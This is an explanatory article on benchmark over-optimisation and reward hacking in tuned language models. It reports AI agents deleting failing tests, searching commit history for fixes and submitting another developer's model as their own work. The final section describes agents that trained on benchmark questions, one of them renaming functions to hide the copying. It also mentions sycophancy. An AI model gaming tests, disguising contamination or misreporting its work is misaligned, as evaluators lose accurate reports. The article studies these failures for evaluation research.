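# Over-optimising tuned models against fixed benchmarks, and detecting it by comparison with the untuned model

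## What it means to tune a model to a benchmark

Developers judge language models largely by benchmarks. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring rule, and developers tune a model towards it when they change the model to raise its score. Often the model also gets better at whatever the benchmark stands for. But the score can keep rising after that improvement has stopped, and sometimes it rises while the model gets worse for the people who use it. *Over-optimisation* is tuning past the point where a higher score goes with a better model. One way to detect it is to compare the tuned model with the untuned one on cases that weren't used in the tuning, and check how much of the improvement appears there.

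### Pretraining and tuning

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which they train a neural network on a large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the preceding text. The resulting *base model* only continues text. It may follow a question with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web. Evaluators therefore put a few solved examples before the question, so that continuing the pattern means answering it. Lambert's 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives the customary numbers as five examples for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and eight for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

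*Tuning* is any change that developers make to a trained model to raise a score. They may train it further on example answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or a second model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They may also produce many versions and keep the best one, which doesn't change any of the versions but still selects for a high score. The *untuned model* is the model as it was before the tuning. It is often a base model, but if a team trains a finished chatbot further on medical questions, the chatbot is the untuned model.

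The *KL divergence* is the usual measure of how far tuning has moved a model from its untuned version. For a given prompt, it is the sum over all outputs y of T(y) · log(T(y)/U(y)), where T(y) and U(y) are the probabilities of y under the tuned and untuned models. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the tuned model gives more probability to outputs that the untuned model would rarely produce. It does not measure whether the change improved the model.

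### The score as a proxy

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the simple recipe behind benchmarks: split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, and rank models on the test set. The results depend heavily on the scoring rule. On MMLU, evaluators can compare the probabilities that a model gives to the four options, or they can let it write an answer, extract the letter and check it against the key. A model can fail the second test by writing a correct answer in the wrong form. Lambert cites a case where a formatting mismatch cut a score from 60% to nearly zero.

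Programming benchmarks have more elaborate rules. In SWE-bench Verified, as the research group Epoch AI describes it, the model receives a description of a bug and the codebase as it stood before the bug was fixed, then writes a patch. The evaluators run one set of tests to check that the bug is gone and another to check that everything else still works.

People care about passing those particular tests only as a sign of *true quality*, which is how well the model does what the benchmark is meant to represent, on cases that matter to its users. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for that quality. It is imperfect partly because the cases are few and particular. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the world in a finite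 number of rooms. The scoring rule is also imperfect, because a fixed test suite checks only the behaviour its writers anticipated, as *TestJack* (2026) points out. A program that acts on the results of its own trial runs can therefore pass every test without fully doing the job.

Benchmarks serve as proxies because true quality can't be measured directly. Any check on a benchmark score therefore has to use a second measure, which may not be closer to true quality.

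### When the score goes up

A rise in the score is compatible with three quite different things happening to the model.

Quality may rise as well, and teams tune towards benchmarks because it often does. Lambert estimates that a large lab works to improve its scores on about fifty evaluations. He also notes that the practice questions published with GSM8K and MATH, a harder maths benchmark, were once good training data. Training on them can make a model better at maths.

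A model's score may also rise while its quality stays the same. Suppose a model solves problems correctly but ends its replies in a form that the answer-extracting program cannot parse. A little training on the expected closing phrase will raise its score a great deal without changing its ability at maths.

Or quality may fall. The proxy in the best-known case was not a fixed benchmark but human approval. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on tuning, describes an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model extremely sycophantic: when a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, it congratulated them. Training on human preferences can produce this if the people who compare answers give too much credit for being supportive and too little for being right. (Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target,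 describes the general pattern.)

In the second and third cases, the score has improved more than quality has. This can happen in at least four ways, which need different remedies.

One is *contamination*, which means that the training data contains the benchmark's own test cases or answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a programming task that called for a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale but specified no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, the list included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. It is hard to see where those could have come from except the tests. Contamination is common enough that OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites its growth as a reason to move to another benchmark.

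A model can also gain from practice on similar material and answer formats, without seeing any test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models and found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, for the same amount of pretraining computation. When they gave every model the same practice on each kind of task, the lead shrank to about half a point. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no lead until the researchers rewrote the questions as lettered multiple choice. So a good part of the apparent progress was skill at that type of test. The researchers, reasonably, do not regard this as malpractice, since answering in the required format is a real skill, but it is not the skill that people take an MMLU score to measure.

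A model can also exploit flaws in the grader. *ImpossibleBench* gives the example of a coding model with access to the tests, which may delete the failing ones instead of fixing the bug. Lambert's lecture mentions an open model that, in 24% of its attempts at SWE-bench tasks, searched the project's history for the later change that had fixed the bug.

The remaining route is luck, which requires no misbehaviour. Running the same model on the same benchmark twice gives slightly different scores. Lambert reports that across 14 models, each run three times, the standard deviation was 0.22 points on MMLU but 1.48 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Suppose a team has twenty equally good versions of a model, runs each once on GPQA and keeps the winner. If the noise is roughly normal, the best of twenty scores will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so the winner will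 appear to have improved by about 2.8 points on average. Running the winner again removes this kind of luck, but a version may also happen to suit the few hundred questions in the benchmark, and that advantage will persist on every run. *Adaptive reuse*, which means repeated testing on the same cases with each result shaping the next version, lets this second kind of luck build up over successive rounds.

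### Over-optimisation and overfitting

Over-optimisation partly resembles *overfitting*, an older and more familiar problem. A model overfits when it has too few examples to learn from and learns their quirks along with the general pattern. Its score rises on the examples it trained on and falls on new ones from the same source. In Lambert's account, an over-optimised model differs because its score improves on new data too, but the measure was never quite right. If a grader gives higher marks to long, confident answers, a model that learns to write them will score better on new prompts as well. More data fixes overfitting but doesn't correct the grader's bias.

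Overfitting and over-optimisation overlap on a fixed benchmark, because the proxy, something like "the score on these 500 questions under this rule", is both a small sample and an imperfect measure. A model that has memorised the 500 answers has overfitted to the sample, and it has also been over-optimised, since its score no longer reflects its quality. Contamination and lucky picks are mostly problems with the sample, and grader flaws are problems with the measure. Practice on formats falls somewhere between, because the skill carries over to any new question in the same format but not to a user who asks in plain prose.

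Evaluators can expose a model that memorised a benchmark's answers by giving it new questions in the same format and marking them with the same grader. This test will miss a model that learned to fool the grader, which evaluators can catch only by changing how they mark answers.

### Small models at the top of a leaderboard

Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, studied an extreme case of contamination by training small models directly on the public test sets of HELM-lite, a ten-task version of a Stanford benchmark suite. The models used three designs from 2019 (BART, T5 and GPT-2) and had between 23 million and 220 million parameters. In one of two experiments, the researchers trained each model on the test sets of nine tasks and held out the tenth. The table shows some results for a BART model with 69 million parameters, next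 to the best score for each task on the public leaderboard as of 1 May 2025.

| Task | Best leaderboard score | Small BART model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 86.3 | 86.5 |
| LegalBench (law) | 75.7 | 99.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.6 | 98.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science), kept back | 97.2 | 0.0 |

The small model came out ahead on all nine of the tasks whose answers it had trained on, including the five not in the table. This is strong evidence that a high score need not mean ability. The zero on OpenBookQA is harder to interpret. The questions have four options, so blind guessing would earn about 25. A model that scores zero is probably producing text that the scorer cannot match to any option. GPT-2 scored 19.2 after the same treatment, which is roughly what guessing would give.

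The tenth task was also a different task rather than a new set of questions for one of the nine, so the experiment gives no direct evidence of how the model would do on fresh MMLU questions, though few people would expect it to do well. Some of a held-out task's content could also still appear in the other nine. Two of the ten tasks draw on the same collection of search-engine questions, but only one supplies a passage to read. When the researchers held out the version without the passage, four of the five BART and T5 models still scored between 71 and 78 on it, compared with 50.2 for the best model on the leaderboard. Presumably they had seen many of the answers while training on the other version.

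Hasan and colleagues compare their models with the leaderboard, not with the same models before training. A small BART model might well have scored zero on OpenBookQA to begin with. Without the score from before training, we cannot tell whether training damaged the model or left its quality unchanged.

### The basic test

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that when the training data overlap with the benchmark, the training error falls and the benchmark score rises, just as they would if the model were really improving. A developer watching the training run would therefore not notice anything wrong. Detecting the problem requires a measurement made outside the training.

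The basic test is to compare the tuned and untuned models on the benchmark, and then on cases that were not used in tuning. If the gain on the benchmark does not carry over to those cases, the tuned model's score has probably improved more than its quality.

The new cases are *held-out cases*, which the developers used neither to tune the model nor to choose between tuned versions. The *benchmark gain* is the tuned model's benchmark score minus the untuned model's, and the *held-out gain* is the same subtraction on the held-out cases. The *gap in gains* is the benchmark gain minus the held-out gain, which statisticians call a difference in differences. A model that gains 12 points on the benchmark and 4 on the held-out cases has a gap of 8 points.

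If a tuned model does worse on new cases, that alone doesn't show it was over-optimised for the benchmark, because the new cases may be harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 83.8% of its attempts at 89 programming tasks, and in 68.0% after the designers of a second benchmark had altered the requirements or the starting code. The altered tasks may be harder, and if they are, any model would lose points on them. The untuned model's scores on both sets would show how much of the 15.8-point fall to expect from the added difficulty.

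Evaluators who lack those scores can use another *comparison model*, meaning any model they run alongside the tuned one as a reference for its score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell by 13.3 points between the same two sets of tasks, so most of Kimi's drop is not specific to Kimi. This comparison doesn't show whether the altered tasks are harder or both developers had tuned towards the originals.

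## Why the score can rise while quality falls

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Later writers sharpened this into Goodhart's law, which doesn't explain why the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The differences matter for tuning because the simplest mechanism, regressional, makes a score overstate the model's quality without making the model worse.

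### Selecting for error

Suppose that a score equals quality plus an independent error. An answer with a very high score probably has both high quality and a positive error, since either one raises the score. Keeping the highest-scoring answers therefore selects for both, which is called the *regressional* effect. If quality and error are normally distributed, an answer that scores s points above average has an expected quality s · Q/(Q + E) points above average, where Q is the variance of quality and E is the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, error accounts for half of the s-point advantage on average.

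Under this formula, expected quality is always the same fraction of the score, so selecting harder still yields better answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derive the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and conclude that it cannot explain falling quality by itself. When quality does fall, either the error has a different distribution or another mechanism is involved.

The distribution of the grader's errors can matter a great deal. Suppose one answer in 10,000 triggers a fault in the grader and receives an enormous score, whatever its quality. Lambert mentions a real fault of this kind, in which reward models give higher scores to answers that repeat rare tokens. A team that draws four answers and keeps the one with the highest score will almost never run into the fault. With 1,000 answers it will do so about 10% of the time, with 10,000 about 63%, and with 100,000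 almost always. By then the team is in effect choosing at random among the answers that trigger the fault, so it loses everything it gained from milder selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the general case. Errors that follow a bell curve do little harm, but if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores.

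### Leaving the range where the proxy was accurate

The proxy's error can also depend on the kind of answer. Tuning changes what a model writes, and a proxy that was accurate on ordinary answers may be badly wrong on the new ones. This is the *extremal* effect. Gao and colleagues give the example of a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. If longer answers are always better in its training data, it will learn to score longer answers higher. Tuning then makes answers longer than any in that data, to the point where extra words no longer help.

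*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply. They are also hard to test for in advance. A developer may find that the proxy agrees very well with human judgments on the untuned model's answers, but that is no evidence about answers the untuned model would hardly ever write.

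The *causal* effect occurs when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't improve quality. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, and their scores on two tests then probably correlate less well than before. Practice on lettered multiple choice seems to be another example, and it explained much of the apparent progress in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

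In the *adversarial* case, another agent manipulates the measure for its own ends, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. A coding model that deletes failing tests is much closer to the adversarial case.

### Measuring the rise and fall

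Finding out how far a model can be tuned towards a proxy before true quality falls requires measuring that quality many times during tuning, and collecting enough human judgments for this is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they tuned language models towards a proxy and tracked the gold score.

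They tuned in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score wins. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Either way, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the untuned model, and counting the untuned model's gold score as zero, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

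- Best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets how quickly quality improves at the start, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to extremal effects. They interpret the proxy score climbing faster than a alone would imply as a sign of regressional effects.

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good because the researchers chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula fits well further from the untuned model, but it can't be right close to it, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

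One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Among a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in averages. The high gold score for the pothole answer also shows that the gold model is an imperfect judge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

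A similar effect appears with human preference data. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then tuned a language model to score well on one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that score no longer carried over to the other reward model.

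Better proxies delayed the fall in quality. In Gao and colleagues' runs, b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times gave no improvement, whereas using four times as many comparisons did. A language model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from tuning, but the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tested only those two sizes.

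### A worked example

Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.3 in the best-of-n formula, both invented values. The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 4, this is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.636. The square root of this, d, is 0.798, so the gold gain is 0.798 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.798), or about 0.61.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold gain over untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
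| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.40 |
| 180,000 | 11.10 | 3.33 | 0.00 |

With four answers, the gain is nearly three quarters of its maximum. It peaks at d = a/2b, which is near n = 43, and returns to zero at twice that distance, d = a/b.

### Why the untuned model gives a late alarm

In this example, a team that samples 1,000 answers will find a real gain of 0.66 over the untuned model, but it would have done better to stop at the peak, at 43 answers. A comparison with the untuned model alone will not show a loss until the team samples more than 180,000 answers, about 4,000 times as many as at the peak.

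With reinforcement learning, the delay is even longer. The gain peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero where log d = a/b, so d has to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, between the two points. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty on it, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d is roughly proportional to the number of steps. If quality peaked at step 200, the model would still beat its untuned version at step 500.

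*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this problem. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, using a cheap model as the grader. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, so comparison with the untuned model still made the training look like a clear success.

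Evaluators therefore also need to save and test *checkpoints*, copies of the model from different points in the tuning. Comparing a model with the untuned version shows whether tuning has helped overall, while comparing it with the previous checkpoint shows whether the latest stretch of tuning has helped. If the team uses these results to decide when to stop tuning, it will need new test cases for the final comparison.

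The training score is not a reliable guide to when quality peaks. In Mahmoud and colleagues' four main runs, it was always highest at or near the last checkpoint, even in the runs where a panel of stronger judges rated quality highest midway through. The gap between the proxy gain and the gain in quality is not enough by itself to locate the peak either. Regressional error makes the proxy gain too large from the start, so a gap can open while quality is still improving.

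### The KL penalty

Developers who use reinforcement learning often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the tuned model's KL divergence from the untuned model. They hope this keeps the model's answers close to the kind on which the proxy is accurate.

Gao and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the KL penalty beyond that of stopping training sooner. With the penalty, the model reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but its gold score was no better. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance. A more recent experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) supports Gao and colleagues' result, as raising the penalty restored the quality of medical answers only once the model had stopped learning.

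*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size increases. Suppose that the chance of an answer getting a reward above t purely through error is 1/t². The untuned model will then score above a million once in a trillion answers. If a tuned model produces such answers once in 100,000 and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the untuned model is only about 0.00015, compared with 0.64 for choosing the best of four answers. Quality has hardly changed, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. Tuning towards rarer and larger errors can raise the average reward without limit while the penalty keeps shrinking.

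Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. On 16,000 answers from a chat model, one reward model's scores were approximately bell-shaped. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards, but the best string was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the reward by around 0.02. They prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

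Gao and colleagues' curves still fell. If their reward models resembled those Kwa and colleagues tested, the most likely explanation is that the errors weren't independent of quality, because the proxy became less accurate as the answers became stranger. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this independence holds in practice.

### Tuning without a reward model

Much of the trouble comes from the reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) lets developers do without a separate one. They train the language model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the untuned model as the reference.

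*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained models of three sizes, with seven settings for how far a model could move from its starting point, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Models allowed to move a long way often did best after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves well, but a formula quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the fit is weak evidence for the logarithm in particular.

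There is no separate proxy for the model to exploit here, so the explanation must be different. Rafailov and colleagues note that the training pairs cover a tiny share of all possible answers and leave the rest almost unconstrained. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons of the first and second, with opposite results. If the untuned model gives those two answers equal probability, DPO requires only that the tuned model do the same. The tuned model can fully satisfy the objective by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each 1% and the third answer 98%, even though the data contain nothing about the third answer.

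Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones tracked the quality of the summaries. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, was more resistant. In DPO the language model also serves as the reward model, so a larger one is probably comparable to a larger proxy reward model. This result therefore probably doesn't conflict with the small effect of language-model size that Gao and colleagues found.

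### Rubrics and automatic checks

Developers have increasingly replaced learned reward models with *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for each prompt. A grading model checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. Rubrics look safer than a learned reward model's score because anyone can read them.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs twenty times as much, also marked the model's answers to a separate set of prompts. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

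A disagreement between two judges doesn't prove that quality fell, since either may be biased. Yang and colleagues reply that a constant bias would move a judge's whole curve up or down without changing its shape. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the model changed.

They attribute this to training against the same rubric throughout. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across prompts, so a model that opens every answer with a list can earn the same point on many of them. When they scored each training step on a random part of the rubric, the decline on science questions shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4 at best.

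A better grader helps more, but it can't fix flaws in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three stronger judges check the criteria that each grader newly began to credit during training. On medical questions, the share that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% with the weaker grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a more accurate one. The panel also compared the model trained with the more accurate grader to the untuned model. It preferred the tuned model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untuned model on 78.4% when it did not. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and very little penalised errors or padding. The tuned model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise.

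*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces a still larger fall to the way rubrics add up points. After training on medical rubrics, a model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-agreed criteria, never used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same judge marked both, so the criteria must account for the difference. When points are added up, a reminder to drink water can count as much as the correct decision about an emergency, and it is far easier to produce. The researchers confirmed this by editing the untuned model's answers. Naming one more item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no more than a harmless rewording might change it.

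In that experiment, comparison with the untuned model made the decline obvious, because quality fell to less than half its starting level. But that result depended on measuring the right thing, and on the domain. When the researchers applied the same method to creative and other writing, two judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the tuned model.

All these studies rely on a model to rate quality. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrow task where quality can be calculated. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, and a language model has to explain the decision by citing the features that determined it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could work out which ones mattered in every case. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several flawed checkers and scored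 it exactly on programs not used in training.

One checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. An explanation that cites nearly every feature passes this test, and the model learned to pad its explanations. Its score from the checker reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact score as the reward raised the true score to 0.871 on average, so the task was learnable.

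Checkers with higher error rates did not always do more damage. Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker favoured the worse of two explanations. The rate was 21% for the checker that rewarded padding and 50%, no better than chance, for another that checked only whether the model had named the right decision. But the second checker did less harm, leaving a true score of 0.714, because nearly every answer passed it and the model had almost nothing to learn from. Flaws that left better explanations ranked above worse ones did no harm. The most dangerous checker seems to be one that over-rewards something the model can easily do more of. The padding checker did damage in all ten repeat runs, though the amount varied and was statistically clear in only seven.

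*Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes the related point that, with rubric rewards, the outcome depends on how accurate the proxy is among the best answers rather than on average. Tuning makes high-scoring answers common, so errors in scoring them matter more.

### How a fixed benchmark differs

Training can use a reward model continually because it can score any answer to any prompt, whereas a fixed benchmark scores only answers to its own cases. Developers who don't train on those cases have to raise their score indirectly, by training on similar questions or choosing among versions of the model. The KL divergence is then a poor guide to how much they have optimised for the score. Gao and colleagues advise against using it even to compare best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning, and when a team picks whichever of many versions happened to score best, that version may differ very little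 from the others.

Benchmark scores are also capped at full marks, which rules out the unlimited rewards in Kwa and colleagues' proof. Ordinary over-optimisation is still possible, since it occurred in the experiments above, where the rubric rewards were capped too.

If a benchmark uses an answer key, the grader makes few mistakes, and the main weakness is that the model can overfit the small number of questions. Gao and colleagues count this overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, but a model that memorises the answers need not get worse at anything else, so quality may level off while the score climbs. Benchmarks that use a rubric, such as HealthBench, are much closer to a reward model, and optimising against them may make quality fall. To see when the fall begins, evaluators have to test several checkpoints with different questions and different marking.

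## Giving the untuned model a fair test

Any fault in the test that lowers the untuned model's score makes the benchmark gain look larger. Such faults are common when the untuned model is a base model, because most tests are now designed for models that follow instructions. Evaluators therefore need to find out how well the untuned model can do under reasonable conditions before they calculate the gain.

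### Failing on format

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested four base models with up to 4 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. The main test put every question inside a *chat template*, the markers that separate a user's message from a chatbot's reply. With the template, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.5% on GPQA. Random guessing would earn 25%, because each question has four options, so the model must often have failed to produce an answer that the scorer recognised. When the researchers removed the template and put a few solved examples before each question, the same model scored 26.0%.

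That rise of 17.5 points required no training and showed no knowledge of science, since 26% is about what the model would score by guessing. Training the model to end every reply with one of the four letters would probably have raised its score about as much, and the developer might have mistaken the gain for better knowledge of science.

The better prompt revealed more of the four models' ability at school maths, raising their average on GSM8K from 20.4% to 45.0%. The main GSM8K test already included ten solved examples, so the chat template itself probably caused many of the failures.

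*BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) points out that models early in pretraining also can't yet answer in the required way, which makes their scores unstable as well as low. Partly for this reason, as Lambert explains, evaluators usually compare the probabilities that a base model gives to the answer options, while since about 2024 they have usually had tuned models write an answer. Someone who subtracts one published score from the other may therefore be comparing results from two different tests.

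A format failure can also look like over-optimisation. Suppose an untuned model can solve 50% of the problems in both the benchmark and the held-out set, but scores only 30% on the benchmark because the scorer can't parse some of its answers. The tuned model solves 55% of both sets and formats every answer correctly. It therefore gains 25 points on the benchmark and 5 on the held-out set. The 20-point gap comes entirely from formatting, because the tuned model's ability to solve the problems improved equally on both sets. If the scorer had rejected as many answers in the held-out set, there would have been no gap, but both gains would have been 20 points too large.

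### How a tripling becomes a gain of five points

Rank and colleagues built PostTrainBench to measure how well AI agents, models that run programs and search the web on their own, can tune other models. Each agent received one base model, one target benchmark and ten hours on a single high-end graphics processor. It could use any training method and almost any data, but was not allowed to train on the benchmark's test cases or start from a different model. The table shows average scores across the four base models, including those of the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and of the official versions that the models' developers tuned to follow instructions.

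| Benchmark | Base models, main test | Base models, few examples | Best agent | Official tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench, easier subset | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
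| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The best agent raised the average score from 7.5, the base models' score in the main test, to 23.2, a gain of 15.7 points. Adding a few examples to the prompt raised the same base models' score by 10.6 points without any training, which reduces the agent's advantage to about five points.

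The remaining five points come entirely from BFCL, which tests whether a model can write the exact command that runs a given piece of software. The average weights each benchmark inversely to how much official tuning raised the score on it, so BFCL, where official tuning added 83.5 points, counts for 7.5% of the total. The agent led by 74.2 points on BFCL, which still added 5.5 points to its lead in the average. On the other six benchmarks, with the same relative weights, the agent averaged 18.9 and the base models with examples averaged 19.4.

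Even the BFCL lead may be mostly due to format. Three of the four base models scored zero on BFCL with examples in the prompt, including Qwen3-4B, which solved 67.7% of HumanEval problems. A model that can write a working Python function can presumably write a single function call, so a better prompt might well have produced a much higher score. The prompt with examples doesn't seem to have suited Gemma-3-4B either, since that model solved 0.5% of HumanEval and 6% of GSM8K, far less than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

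However, the five-point comparison is unfair to the agents. The base models had examples to copy on every benchmark, while the tuned models had them only on GSM8K. Some tuned models would probably have scored higher with examples too. A fair comparison would give each model the prompt that suits it best, and neither 15.7 nor 5.1 comes from such a comparison.

Rank and colleagues deliberately kept the prompt fixed to isolate what the agents achieved by training. They expect agents to reach an average of about 30 fairly easily, because that mostly requires teaching a base model to follow instructions and format its answers. Only five of the 22 combinations in their ranking, each pairing an agent's model with the software that runs it, scored above the base models given examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.6), GPT-5.2 (21.4), GPT-5.4 (20.2) and GPT-5.1 Codex Max (19.7) followed Opus 4.6. These results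 are from March 2026, and newer agents would presumably do better.

### Narrow wins and broken rules

In three cases, a model tuned by an agent scored higher than the official version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max tuned Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, against 67% for Google's version. An agent also tuned SmolLM3-3B to 91% on BFCL, against 84% for the official version. On GPQA, an agent's version of Gemma-3-4B scored 33%, against 31% for the official one. That gap is about nine questions out of 448 and could easily be luck, especially as it is one of the best results from many runs.

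The BFCL wins are too large to dismiss in that way, but they don't mean the agents made better models. Google tuned Gemma for conversation, coding, many languages and much else, whereas each agent had only one target. The official model's scores are a useful guide to what is possible, but measuring what an agent's tuning added requires a comparison with the base model.

The agents could also run the benchmark's evaluation script while they worked and used the results to decide what to try next. So even a run that followed every rule produced a benchmark gain with no held-out gain to compare it with.

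Many runs broke the rules. Rank and colleagues had another AI model inspect the code from each run for forbidden data or models, and gave any run that failed this check the base model's score. Among the agents they added later, the check flagged contamination 23 times, across five agents. Opus 4.6 was flagged 12 times in 84 runs, and eight of the 12 flags were on HumanEval. In one run it copied problems from the benchmark and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B as its own work.

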